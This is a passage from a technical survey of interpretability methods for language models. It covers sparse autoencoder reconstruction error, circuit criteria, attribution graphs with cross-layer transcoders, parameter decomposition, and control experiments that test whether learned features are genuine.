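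Bhalla and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a dictionary can handle such a shape. It can capture the shape with a small fixed group of latents that are all used at every point, shatter it by giving each region its own latents, or dilute it over many redundant latents with overlapping regions. They first tested dictionaries on artificial data, made by adding together a few shapes at a time from a set of 48 that included circles, spheres and Möbius strips. Dictionaries with very few active latents shattered the shapes, those with about four captured them best, and those with many diluted them.

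They then trained dictionaries of five designs on layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B and kept only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each real shape, they added latents one at a time and measured how well the group reconstructed it. The reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the shape occupies, so no small group had captured it. For years, most dictionaries had some latents that responded to the last digit, activating every ten years, and others that carried information about the decade. For the days of the week, different latents covered different days.

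This is good evidence that dictionaries split curved features into pieces, but it shows little about the size of the error. As Bhalla and colleagues point out, a dictionary that reconstructs activations well must also preserve their shapes. The best evidence that curvature increases the error still comes from the artificial datasets of Zaher and colleagues. In a language model, most of a curved feature may be present in x̂, divided among latents that are each described without mention of a circle. A person who reads the dictionary one latent at a time would miss the feature even if the error were zero.

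Shapes split across several latents can sometimes be recovered. Bhalla and colleagues modelled which latents are usually active together and which exclude one another, then looked for tightly connected groups. This recovered the shapes for temperature, colour and political bias, and revealed a new one for how uncertain a scientific measurement is. Grouping latents by the similarity of their decoder directions did not work. Bhalla and colleagues regard the method as a workaround because latents that serve several purposes make the groups less distinct.

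### Features spread over layers

A model can build a feature across several layers, each adding a part. A dictionary trained on one layer has access only to the feature's form at that layer. If this causes much of the error, dictionaries for earlier parts of the model should help predict it.

Engels and colleagues found that reconstructions of the components that feed into layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B (the attention output, the MLP output and the earlier residual stream) predict a little of the error at that layer. These reconstructions accounted for 6 to 10% of the total error and 4 to 14% of the nonlinear error. The layer's own reconstruction accounted for half of the nonlinear error, but this isn't informative, because the nonlinear error is by definition partly a function of that reconstruction. The low figures do not rule out features spread over layers, because if the dictionaries for the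 earlier components miss the same feature, their reconstructions can't be used to predict it.

Researchers have also trained dictionaries on many layers at once, and Shi and colleagues report that some of the resulting latents have a substantial effect at most layers. This could happen because features are spread over layers, or because a feature persists from one layer to the next. In either case, a dictionary trained on a single layer could reconstruct that layer's share of the feature without error.

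*ReSAE* (2026) gives a better reason to consider layers together. This method removes a linearly predictable component of the activations, trains dictionaries on the rest, and restores the removed component through a chain of linear maps. On Pythia-1.4B, these dictionaries explained 78 to 86% of the variance, less than ordinary ones, but preserved more of the model's predictions when researchers replaced several layers at once. The extra error evidently had less effect on those predictions. The dictionaries' latents also duplicated one another less.

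### Encoder mistakes

A dictionary can contain the right directions and still produce errors because its encoder selects the wrong ones. The encoder selects directions in a single step, but finding the best few among many thousands is a hard search problem. If poor selection causes much of the error, a slower, more thorough search through the same directions should remove that part.

Engels and colleagues tried this with gradient pursuit, an algorithm that builds up a reconstruction step by step. They kept the decoder frozen and allowed as many active latents on each token as the encoder had used. The total FVU fell by only 3 to 5%, and the nonlinear FVU hardly changed. This counts against the simplest version of their account, in which the nonlinear error comes from the encoder's mistakes. It doesn't refute the account, because the decoder's directions could also be wrong, and a better encoder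 can't correct those. Gradient pursuit is also not guaranteed to find the best reconstruction.

Shrinkage would be another kind of encoder mistake. O'Neill and colleagues calculated the single rescaling factor that would minimise the error of the Gemma Scope reconstructions, and it was close to 1. The reconstructions are therefore about the right length for what they contain, and the 10% by which they fall short of the activations probably reflects missing content rather than shrinkage.

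### Noise

Finally, some of the error may be noise that is not worth explaining. Noise here means variation that has no description much shorter than itself, such as small leftovers from many unrelated computations. It cannot mean randomness in the usual sense, because a transformer's activations are practically the same each time it reads the same text.

Noise of this kind should be hard for any dictionary to learn, and Gao and colleagues' experiment with Gaussian data confirmed that it would produce something like the observed floor. Such noise should also affect the model less than meaningful content does. The evidence for this is weaker, because restoring either part of the error improved the predictions roughly in proportion to its size, and restoring a mostly inert part should have improved them less.

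Engels and colleagues trained new dictionaries on the two parts, which explained 46% and 41% of their variance, so there is some structure left to find. But a dictionary can also explain some of the variance of pure noise, so a fair test would compare these figures with results for random vectors of the same size and covariance. Until someone does this, both parts may contain noise. Based on the simulations, most of it would be in the linear error, which is the part people are most inclined to attribute to missing features.

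## Tracing the computation: circuits, replacement models and error nodes

Even a dictionary with no reconstruction error would only show which latents are active on each token, not how the model computes one set of latents from another. For example, an 18-layer research model at Anthropic assigns a 65% probability to "basketball" as the next word after "Fact: Michael Jordan plays the sport of". Latents for Michael Jordan, sport and basketball are all active, but you can't tell from that list whether the prediction depends on the word "sport" or only on the name.

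*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes several gaps between finding a feature and understanding a computation. Removing a feature can show that it matters to the model without showing what it does. Someone who knows what every feature does must still work out how the features depend on one another. An explanation that closes these gaps for one behaviour is usually called a circuit, meaning a set of components and connections that together carry out the behaviour.

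### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The best-known criteria for judging a circuit come from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), where Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences like the earlier one about Juana and Kristi. They scored the model by subtracting the logit of the wrong name from the logit of the right one and averaging over many sentences. A logit is the raw score that a model converts into a probability. To score a circuit, they replaced all activations outside it with averages from similar sentences and ran the model again.

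Write F for the score, M for the whole model, C for the circuit, and C∖K for the circuit after someone also removes a set of parts K. The three criteria are:

- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)| is small for every set K of parts of the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every part v of the circuit, there is some set K of other parts such that removing v as well as K changes the circuit's score a lot.

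Completeness is the least obvious of these. Suppose a model's answer is the sum of the outputs of a main part, which outputs 1, and a backup part, which outputs 1 only when the main part is inactive. A researcher who watches the model work normally sees only the main part active, and so proposes a circuit containing only that part.

| Removed | Whole model | Circuit with only the main part |
|---|---|---|
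| Nothing | 1 | 1 |
| Main part | 1 | 0 |

The circuit is perfectly faithful, but it wrongly implies that the model will fail without the main part. The incompleteness is |1 − 0| = 1, as large as the behaviour itself. Adding the backup to the circuit fixes this. The backup also passes the minimality test, because removing it changes the result once the main part is gone.

Wang and colleagues found a circuit of 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small, including backup heads that take over when the heads that normally copy the right name are missing. It is one of the most carefully studied circuits in a language model. The whole model scored 3.56 and the circuit came within 0.46 of that, so it kept 87% of the score. Completeness was harder to establish because a set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, far too many to test one by one. The circuit stayed fairly close to the model for most of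 the sets the researchers tried removing, but a search for the worst case found sets whose removal left the two far apart, so the circuit is incomplete by the strict definition.

The effect of removing a single component is hard to interpret when other components can compensate for the loss. Hu and colleagues cite evidence that when attention heads are removed, later components partly compensate, to a degree that depends on the input. They also describe an experiment on mice preparing to move, in which the two sides of the brain partly compensated for each other. When researchers briefly silenced the relevant area on one side, its activity soon recovered, but it didn't when they silenced both sides. Removing components together can therefore reveal a dependence that removing them one at a time would miss.

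Published circuits meet these standards to very different degrees. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns similar criteria into statistical tests and applies them to six circuits from the literature. A circuit for completing the documentation of Python functions passed the minimality test. Removing 20% of the connections from two other circuits had little effect on how well they approximated the model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) cites work by Miller and colleagues showing that seemingly minor changes to the method of ablation can greatly change a circuit's faithfulness score.

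A circuit's size depends on how much of the output it has to reproduce. Kervadec, Lysova and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Computation Density in LLMs*, looked for the subgraph of a given size that best approximates a model's full prediction. A small subgraph, mostly in the early layers, was enough to reproduce the most likely tokens. A circuit that reproduces the model's top token may therefore leave much of the rest of the prediction unexplained.

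### Causal scrubbing

The criteria above test only which parts belong to a circuit. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* tests a claim about what each part computes by converting it into a list of activation swaps that should be harmless if the claim is true. If a part computes only some property of the input, replacing its activation with one from any other input that shares the property should leave the behaviour unchanged.

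Redwood tried the method on a small network that classifies whether a string of parentheses is balanced. Suppose someone claims that one part of the network checks whether there are as many opening as closing parentheses, that another checks whether the closing ones ever get ahead, and that the output depends only on these two checks. The tester runs the network on "(())", which is balanced, but replaces the first part's activation with one from "))((", which has equal numbers, and the second part's with one from "((()", where the closing ones never get ahead. Neither of those strings is balanced, but if the claim is right, the network should still answer "balanced". The tester repeats this with many random swaps and measures how much of the network's performance remains.

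This is a demanding test of a specific hypothesis, because it scrambles every detail of the input that the hypothesis doesn't mention. But a vague hypothesis passes easily. For example, the hypothesis that every activation depends on the entire input permits no swaps, so the network runs normally and the hypothesis gets a perfect score. A scrubbing result therefore means little unless we also know how much the hypothesis allowed the tester to scramble.

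### Circuits made of latents

Attention heads and whole MLPs are large units that each do many unrelated things, so a circuit built from them can be faithful but hard to understand. Marks and colleagues instead built what they call sparse feature circuits from dictionary latents. They treat every active latent at each layer as a node, and the reconstruction error as one more. They choose which nodes to keep by estimating how much the model's output would change if a node took its value from a different input. The estimate is roughly the change in the node's value multiplied by the output's sensitivity to that value, which takes much less computation than rerunning the model for every latent.

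Including the error nodes makes the decomposition exact, so anything the circuit misses is due to the choice of nodes and not to the dictionaries. It also shows where the dictionaries fail, because an error node with a large effect means that the computation depends on something nobody can interpret. A lot of the computation in Pythia-70M depended on such nodes. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, as described in the section on splicing. Removing those for attention and MLP outputs did less harm, probably because the rest of the stream bypasses them. A small circuit of this kind can therefore account for most of a behaviour even though some of its most important nodes have no interpretation.

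### Replacing the model's MLPs

Marks and colleagues' latents describe activations, so the model's own MLPs still do the work between them. Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic replaced the MLPs themselves with a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its latents reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of the MLP there and at every later layer. The predicted output at layer ℓ is the sum of everything written to it:

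ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Here a(1) is the list of latent values at layer 1, and the matrix D(1→ℓ) determines what those latents write to layer ℓ. Training minimises the squared error summed over all layers, plus a sparsity penalty. The largest transcoder for the 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token. Its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, the largest had 30 million latents, with an average of 235 active per token and an error of 21.7%.

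The strictest test uses a replacement model, in which the transcoder replaces every MLP at once and attention works as usual. For the 18-layer model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. To exclude trivial prompts, the test used only those that the original model got right with a confidence below 80%, so the figure for ordinary text would probably be higher. Errors in early layers change the inputs to later latents and accumulate, so an error of 11.5% in the MLP outputs was enough to lose half of the correct answers on these prompts.

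Because of this gap, the explanations come from a local replacement model, which the researchers build separately for each prompt. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* explains that this model adds the reconstruction error back, so that every MLP output is the same as in the original model. It also freezes the factors that rescale activations and the attention patterns, which are the weights that set how much each token takes from each earlier one. The local model then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt. This match is not evidence that the local model is right, because the researchers added back whatever the reconstruction missed.

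Freezing attention patterns and scaling makes the attribution graph simple to compute, because the only nonlinear steps left are the latents' own thresholds. One latent's effect on another is then the first latent's value times a fixed weight, and a latent's value before its threshold is the sum of the contributions it receives. For instance, it might receive 1.5 from a latent for "plays", 1.0 from a latent for "sport" and 0.5 from an error node, for a total of 3.0. The graph shows these contributions as arrows between latents, input tokens, error nodes and outputs. Error nodes have arrows going out but none coming in.

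The graph for the Michael Jordan prompt shows two paths to "basketball". One runs from "plays" and "sport" to latents that favour naming a sport, and raises the logits of several sports. The other runs from the name to latents for basketball. When the researchers suppressed the latents on either path, the "basketball" logit changed a lot while the other path changed relatively little, so the model uses both paths, which the list of latents had not established.

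### The replacement and completeness scores

How much of a graph consists of readable nodes, and how much of errors? To measure this, Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every arrow and divide by the total arriving at its target, so that the shares coming into each node add up to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, then

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

gives the influence of every node on every other along paths of any length. A path's strength is the product of the shares along it.

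Two scores follow from this. *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) describes the replacement score as the fraction of influence on the output that can be followed all the way back to the input tokens without meeting an error node:

replacement = sum over input tokens of B(output, token)

Since every path back from the output ends at either a token or an error node, the remainder is the influence that starts in errors. The completeness score is more lenient. For each node it takes the share of the input that doesn't come from errors, and then averages over nodes according to their influence on the output:

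completeness = Σ w(t) × [1 − error share of t] ÷ Σ w(t)

The sums run over nodes t that have inputs, w(t) is the influence of t on the output, and the output itself has a weight of 1. (This is a different quantity from Wang and colleagues' completeness, which compares a circuit with the model after removals.)

If every node in a chain gets 80% of its input from the previous node and 20% from an error node, completeness is 0.80 however long the chain is. But the replacement score is 0.80³, about 0.51, for three steps and 0.80², or 0.64, for two. Shortening the chain therefore raises the replacement score even if each step is explained no better.

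Ameisen and colleagues compared their cross-layer transcoder with ordinary transcoders trained separately on each layer, again with 10 million latents in total. They found that switching to the cross-layer design improved their graphs more than any other single change. They report the scores below for a representative prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". The path lengths are for another prompt, an analogy about capital cities.

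| | Completeness | Replacement | Average path length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per-layer transcoders | 0.78 | 0.37 | 3.7 |
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.80 | 0.61 | 2.3 |

The replacement score rose by 0.24 and completeness by only 0.02. If every step is explained equally well, the replacement scores should be about 0.78^3.7 ≈ 0.40 and 0.80^2.3 ≈ 0.60, which are close to the measured values. Improving completeness alone would give 0.80^3.7 ≈ 0.44, while shortening the paths alone would give 0.78^2.3 ≈ 0.56. So shorter paths could account for most of the gain.

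That estimate combines numbers from two prompts, but the replacement and completeness scores for the "telephone" prompt alone point to the same conclusion. A trace back from the output meets an error node with total probability 1 − replacement, and the average chance of meeting one at each step is 1 − completeness. Dividing the first probability by the second gives the average number of steps before the trace ends, which is 0.63 ÷ 0.22 ≈ 2.9 for the per-layer transcoders and 0.39 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.0 for the cross-layer one.

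Shorter paths are an improvement if the steps they remove only repeat earlier ones. On the analogy prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contains a seven-step path of latents for Copenhagen, each activating the next. The cross-layer transcoder collapses them into latents at the first layer. But the per-layer graph also shows latents for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, which the cross-layer graph omits. Ameisen and colleagues say that if this reinforcement happens in the model, their cross-layer graph is unfaithful to it.

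The training objective may even encourage such shortcuts. The sparsity penalty depends on a latent's value times the length of all the vectors it writes, joined into one. Suppose a model computes P at one layer and uses it to derive Q at the next. Two latents, one for each step, that each write a vector of length 1 add about 1 + 1 = 2 to the penalty. A single early latent that writes both vectors adds about √(1² + 1²) ≈ 1.4. If P and Q always occur together in the training data, the single latent reconstructs the activations just as well with a lower penalty, but the graph no longer shows that Q depends on P.

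Later work reports higher scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library for training cross-layer transcoders, reports replacement scores of about 0.8 and completeness of about 0.95 on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, with 70 to 80% of the variance explained. These are different and mostly smaller models, so the figures don't show that the method has improved by that much. *Cross-Layer TopK*, which chooses the active latents across all layers together, reached a replacement score of 0.617 and completeness of 0.902 with 360 active latents per token. In the same comparison, a JumpReLU design had the worst FVU of the four designs but the second-best replacement score. Its 452 active latents per token gave influence more paths through interpretable features. Replacement scores, like reconstruction errors, are hard to interpret without the number of active latents.

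An unreadable graph can also easily get a perfect score. According to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026), a graph that uses all of a model's own MLP neurons has a replacement score of 1.0.

### From the graph to an explanation

A full attribution graph can have millions of arrows even for a short prompt, so nobody reads one whole. The researchers prune it, keeping the nodes and arrows with the most influence on the output, and count whatever they removed as error. For one prompt that the model completes with an acronym, this had the following effect:

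| Nodes kept | Completeness |
|---|---|
| 236 | 0.87 |
| 137 | 0.83 |
| 55 (default setting) | 0.70 |
| 27 | 0.58 |

Even 55 nodes are a lot to interpret, so the researchers group similar latents by hand and draw a diagram of the groups that seem to matter. They deliberately don't measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for, because the diagrams leave out "boring" but necessary parts, such as latents that recognise a maths problem. That is reasonable for exploring a model, but the published scores therefore describe much larger graphs than the diagrams people remember. The diagrams can be scored too. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses Neuronpedia's versions of the two scores, which count only the influence that passes through latents someone has grouped. Neuronpedia is a website for exploring latents.

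One also has to check that the model behaves as the graph predicts. In the graph for 36 + 59, one path in Claude 3.5 Haiku handles the last digits and others handle the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the latents for a number ending in 6 made the model answer 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 to 9 but kept the right tens digit. This is an impressive confirmation, but suppressing the latents for a number ending in 9 gave 91, not the 92 expected by the same logic.

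More systematic tests gave mixed results. Ameisen and colleagues removed every latent in the graphs for 20 prompts, one at a time, and compared the effect on later latents with the influence the graph assigned. The rank correlation was 0.72, but this test is partly circular. With attention frozen, the direct effect of one latent on the next is almost bound to appear, so only the indirect effects are a real test. They also made the same small changes to activations in the local replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the agreement got much worse over further layers. Larger dictionaries did slightly worse than smaller ones on this test, although they reconstructed activations better.

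In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the team estimated that its graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts it tried. Some of the failures are due to error nodes. When a prompt used scrambled spelling to ask for malware, almost all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the team could not trace why the model refused. Other failures involve inactive latents. Haiku has "can't answer" latents that it suppresses when it recognises a name. A graph of active latents doesn't show them, even though their inactivity is why the model answers.

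### Explaining attention

Frozen attention causes a different kind of gap, which neither score detects. Consider the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt". The model predicts "Sally", and the attribution graph traces this to the earlier "Sally". It leaves out the more interesting step, which is that the model attended to that word because it followed "Aunt". Similarly, for a multiple-choice question, the graph shows that the model answered "B" because it attended to option B, but not how it recognised option B as correct. Ameisen and colleagues say that their graphs are "essentially useless" in many such cases. Such a graph can still have a high replacement score, because all of the influence it traces runs through readable nodes.

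In principle, one can break attention down into latents too. Before the final normalisation, the attention one token pays to another is the dot product of a query q, computed from the first token's activation, and a key k, computed from the second's. If both activations are sums of latents plus an error, then

q · k = (query latents + query error) · (key latents + key error)

and multiplying this out gives one term for every pair of latents. A term might say, for instance, that a latent for "Aunt" on the current token and a latent for "a name after Aunt" on an earlier one together raise the attention between them. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) developed this approach in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* and used it to add explanations of attention to attribution graphs.

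With 100 active latents on each token, a single attention head's score for one pair of tokens has 10,000 terms, one for each pair of latents, and several heads may contribute to the same computation. Errors in the query and key also compound. If latents account for 80% of each, and all contributions have the same sign, then pairs of latents account for only 0.8 × 0.8 = 64% of the attention score. A dictionary that is accurate enough for tracing MLPs may therefore be too inaccurate for attention.

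### Decomposing the weights

Every method so far starts from activations, and so begins with a reconstruction error. Parameter decomposition starts from the weights instead. Shi and colleagues treat it as one of four main families of methods for recovering features. The aim is to write the network's weights W as a sum of components,

W = P₁ + P₂ + … + Pₙ

such that the network needs only a few of the components on any one input and each component is simple. A component is then a candidate mechanism, something the network does, whereas a latent stands for something it represents.

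For example, a layer that triples its first input and multiplies its second by five can be split into one component that does the tripling and another that does the multiplying by five. On the input (1, 0), the second component can be removed without changing the output, (3, 0). Alternatively, the first component could triple the first input and multiply the second by 2.5, while the second component also multiplies the second input by 2.5. These components also add up to the original weights, but the input (0, 1) now needs both. The first split is better because it uses fewer components per input.

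*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) uses training to search for such splits automatically. It splits each weight matrix into the simplest possible components, in which a single input direction controls a single output direction. A second network predicts how much each component matters on a given input. The method then turns down the components predicted to be unimportant by random amounts and penalises any change in the output. Using random amounts, instead of always switching these components off completely, makes it harder to find a split that works only for one particular combination of amounts. In tests on small networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew, the method recovered those mechanisms.

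If the components add up exactly to W, they leave out none of the weights and there is no error node. The computation standard becomes easier to meet, because the parts are pieces of the actual computation, including attention, rather than of a substitute trained to imitate it. But a large model might need a huge number of components on every input, and some of them might do nothing that a person could describe. An exact sum is also not an achievement by itself, since any matrix can be split in infinitely many ways. Researchers must also show that few components are active, that removing the others is harmless, and that the active ones make sense. In 2025 Ameisen and colleagues described the initial successes of parameter decomposition as small in scale, and results on small networks with known mechanisms are weak evidence about large language models.

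## Checking that the features and their descriptions are right

Attribution graphs and splicing scores are only as informative as the latents they use. A dictionary can reconstruct activations well and preserve the model's predictions but still divide the activations into the wrong units, or have wrong descriptions for good units. To check for these errors, researchers test dictionaries on data with known features, compare them with dictionaries that had little chance to learn anything, retrain them from a different starting point, and test the descriptions on new text.

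### Known answers

The most direct test is to make artificial activations from chosen features and see whether a dictionary finds them. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and added up about 20 of them to make each activation. They trained dictionaries with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20, so a perfect dictionary was possible. They counted a true direction as recovered if some latent's direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, an angle of less than about 37 degrees.

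When all the features were equally common, a BatchTopK dictionary explained about 67% of the variance but recovered only 3 of the 3,200 directions. JumpReLU and Matryoshka dictionaries (nested dictionaries of several sizes, trained together) also recovered almost none. But a TopK dictionary recovered 99.9% of the directions, so the BatchTopK result is not a limit on what other designs can recover.

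In the more realistic version, some features are much more common than others. As mentioned earlier, dictionaries explained about 71% of the variance in this test but found fewer than a tenth of the features. TopK was again the exception, finding 43% of the features, about five times as many, with the same explained variance. You therefore couldn't have used explained variance to tell which dictionary had found more features.

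A rough calculation shows why latents with the wrong directions can still reconstruct activations well. Among 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, the one nearest to a given activation typically has a cosine similarity of about 0.34 with it. Using that direction removes 0.34², or about 12%, of the activation's squared length. If each further latent removes the same share of what is left, 20 latents leave 0.88²⁰, or about 8%. Directions unrelated to the true ones could therefore explain around 90% of the variance, given a careful enough search for which ones to use.

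Something similar happens with matching pursuit, an encoder that picks latents one at a time in this way. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) found that dictionaries with this encoder use the overlap between features to reconstruct better without learning the features themselves. Their artificial data has 16,384 features, including correlated features and hierarchies in which some features can occur only when a "parent" feature does. TopK did best on this data too. In tests by Korznikov and colleagues with 20 active latents, TopK explained 90% of the variance, and the true features had an average similarity of 0.64 to their nearest latents. BatchTopK explained 80%, with an average similarity of 0.32.

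Both kinds of artificial data assume that features are directions, which may make the task easier than it is in a real model. Board games avoid this assumption because the network is trained in the usual way, and researchers still know the exact state of the board. In *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) used a transformer trained on the written moves of 16 million chess games. It predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, so it must keep track of the board somehow.

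Shi and colleagues summarise two ways of scoring dictionaries on board games. Coverage measures how well a single latent can classify each property of the board, such as a knight being on a certain square. Board reconstruction first selects latents for each property that are right at least 95% of the time on one set of games. It then predicts that property in new games whenever any of those latents is active.

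| | Coverage | Board reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Best dictionaries | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probes | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Dictionaries for an untrained transformer | 0.11 | 0.01 |

Linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on labelled activations, can detect almost all the board properties. The coverage score shows that the dictionaries often lack a single latent for a given property. Board reconstruction scores are much higher than coverage scores, which suggests that several latents often share a property, each accurate when active but inactive in some cases where the property holds. The comparison with probes is a little unfair to dictionaries, since probes are trained on labels for the properties, but it is still a fair test of a claim to have found all of a model's features. Karvonen and colleagues warn that a different rule for rebuilding the board could change the comparison.

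### Random controls

Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers have to judge a feature dictionary by indirect scores. A good score is evidence that the dictionary has learned the model's features only if a dictionary that hasn't learned them scores worse.

Korznikov and colleagues tested this on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with three handicapped kinds of dictionary. In the first, the decoder directions stay random throughout training. In the second, the encoder stays random except for its thresholds. In the third, which they call "soft-frozen", each decoder direction can move but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. These are the results for BatchTopK with 160 active latents:

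| Dictionary | Explained variance | Classification with one latent | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The classification test picks the latent most closely related to a concept, such as a profession or a language, and measures how well that latent sorts texts by the concept. Guessing would score 0.50. The editing test changes latents so that, for example, the model's output places Paris in Japan but still gives French as the language Parisians speak. On a test of how well descriptions predict when latents are active, the soft-frozen dictionary scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

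Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they conclude that their baselines "match" trained dictionaries. The comparison in their abstract takes the best of the three baselines for each score, and no single baseline does well on every score. For example, only about 30% of the frozen encoder's latents had a description score above 0.7. In significance tests over both models and several layers, full training gave better explained variance in all 30 comparisons, better classification in 21 and better editing in 20.

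The soft-frozen dictionary is also much less random than its name suggests. The encoder is not constrained at all, and the limit on the decoder still leaves the latents plenty of room to learn. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a feature at right angles to that point, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

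The editing test's score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same, so an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. At layer 19 of Gemma, and in Llama-3-8B, even the fully trained dictionaries scored only 0.51 to 0.53. The frozen dictionaries came close to those scores, but this means little because the trained ones barely did better than an edit that does nothing.

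Even allowing for these objections, good scores on classification, editing and descriptions are weak evidence that the features are right, because dictionaries with random parts achieve most of the performance of fully trained ones. Among tens of thousands of latents, some will match any given concept by chance. Other tests better distinguish fully trained dictionaries from partly random ones. Shi and colleagues report that frozen dictionaries do worse at controlling a particular behaviour when only a few latents are edited.

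Another control trains the dictionary as usual but randomises the model's weights. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies of those models with random weights. They also included a control that gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared, so that the activations could not be used to identify the token.

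In the largest model, descriptions of latents scored about as well for the random copies as for the trained model, while the control was near chance. The gap was wider in the smallest models, which fits Bricken and colleagues' finding that such scores did distinguish a trained one-layer model from a random one. Reconstruction was often similar too. (Splicing can't settle the matter, because an untrained model predicts badly with or without it.)

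An untrained transformer still turns different words into different activations, so a dictionary can contain latents for single words, which are very easy to describe. In one random copy, a latent in layer 12 was active on the word "small" and another in layer 24 on "tasks". Descriptions like these are accurate, but they don't involve anything the model has learned.

Heap and colleagues found a difference between trained models and their random copies when they measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. In the trained models, this spread increased from layer to layer, and some latents that were active on many different tokens still had accurate descriptions. In the random copies, most latents were active on only one or a few tokens at every depth. An average description score does not show this difference, so it should come with a measure of how abstract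 the latents are.

### Different seeds and widths

Training a dictionary again often gives a substantially different list of features, though the list should stay much the same if it captures the model's features. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, cites a finding by Paulo and Belrose that dictionaries trained identically except for the random seed share only about 30% of their latents.

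The differences between runs have two possible explanations. If the model has far more features than the dictionary can hold, each run might find a different but correct subset of them. Or the runs might divide the same content in different ways, just as the activation (1, 2) in the earlier example could be split into either of two pairs of directions. Hu and colleagues cite evidence for the second explanation from a study in which individual latents varied between runs but the subspaces they occupied were reproducible. Either way, one dictionary can't be the complete list of the model's features. A latent that appears in every run is a better candidate for a feature of the model than one that appears once.

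Changing the dictionary's width also changes its latents. Bricken and colleagues found one base64 latent in their smallest dictionary and three in a larger one, an effect called feature splitting. Training rewards this. Suppose base64 text always produces the same direction plus a small component that is +0.3 in half of the cases and −0.3 in the other half. A single base64 latent leaves a squared error of 0.3² = 0.09. Two latents, one for each half, leave no error, and only one is active at a time. A dictionary with spare latents will therefore split the feature whether or not the model treats the halves differently.

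Leask and colleagues, whom Hu and colleagues cite, concluded in 2025 that sparse autoencoders do not break a model's activity into a unique set of features. This makes it hard to say how many features a model has, and so what share of them a dictionary contains.

The number of units may be more stable when researchers decompose weights instead. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment on a language model with 67 million parameters. The researchers varied the number of available weight components from half to four times the original number, but only about 6,500 to 7,000 were ever in use. In transcoders for the same model, the number of live latents grew with the size of the dictionary. A stable count is encouraging but doesn't prove that the components are the right ones. The same decomposition failed one of its own tests, because a search found combinations of supposedly unimportant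 components whose removal drastically changed the model's output.

### Feature absorption

Some mistakes are systematic because the training objective favours them. In feature absorption, a general latent stays inactive in some cases where it should be active, because a more specific latent represents the general feature in those cases.

Suppose a model has an "animal" feature in the direction (1, 0) and a "dog" feature in the direction (0, 1). Dogs are animals, so the word "dog" activates both, and its activation is (1, 1). The word "horse" activates only the first, giving (1, 0). Two dictionaries reconstruct both words perfectly:

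| Word | Activation | Faithful dictionary | Absorbing dictionary |
|---|---|---|---|
| horse | (1, 0) | "animal" (1, 0) | "animal" (1, 0) |
| dog | (1, 1) | "animal" (1, 0) and "dog" (0, 1) | "dog" (1, 1) |

The absorbing dictionary represents "dog" with one latent, while the faithful one uses two. It has the same error and a lower L0, so training favors it. To compute the "animal" latent, its encoder only has to subtract the second coordinate from the first, which gives 1 for "horse" and 0 for "dog".

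The resulting "animal" latent isn't active on dogs, but it looks accurate because it is active on horses, cats and sparrows and never on anything that isn't an animal. Someone who used it to check whether the model recognises animals would wrongly conclude that the model doesn't recognise dogs as animals. Removing the latent from a sentence about dogs would also have no effect, so the model would seem not to use the "animal" feature there, even though the "dog" latent contains it.

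Splitting is easier to notice than absorption because several narrow latents appear where one broad latent was expected. In absorption, the broad latent still exists but fails to activate in some cases, which nobody would guess from its strongest examples. Reconstruction and splicing tests can't reveal this because other latents supply what the broad one leaves out. Retraining with another seed may not help either, since the training incentive is the same. Detecting absorption requires collecting many cases of the concept, including very specific ones, and checking that the latent is active on all of them.

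### Testing the descriptions

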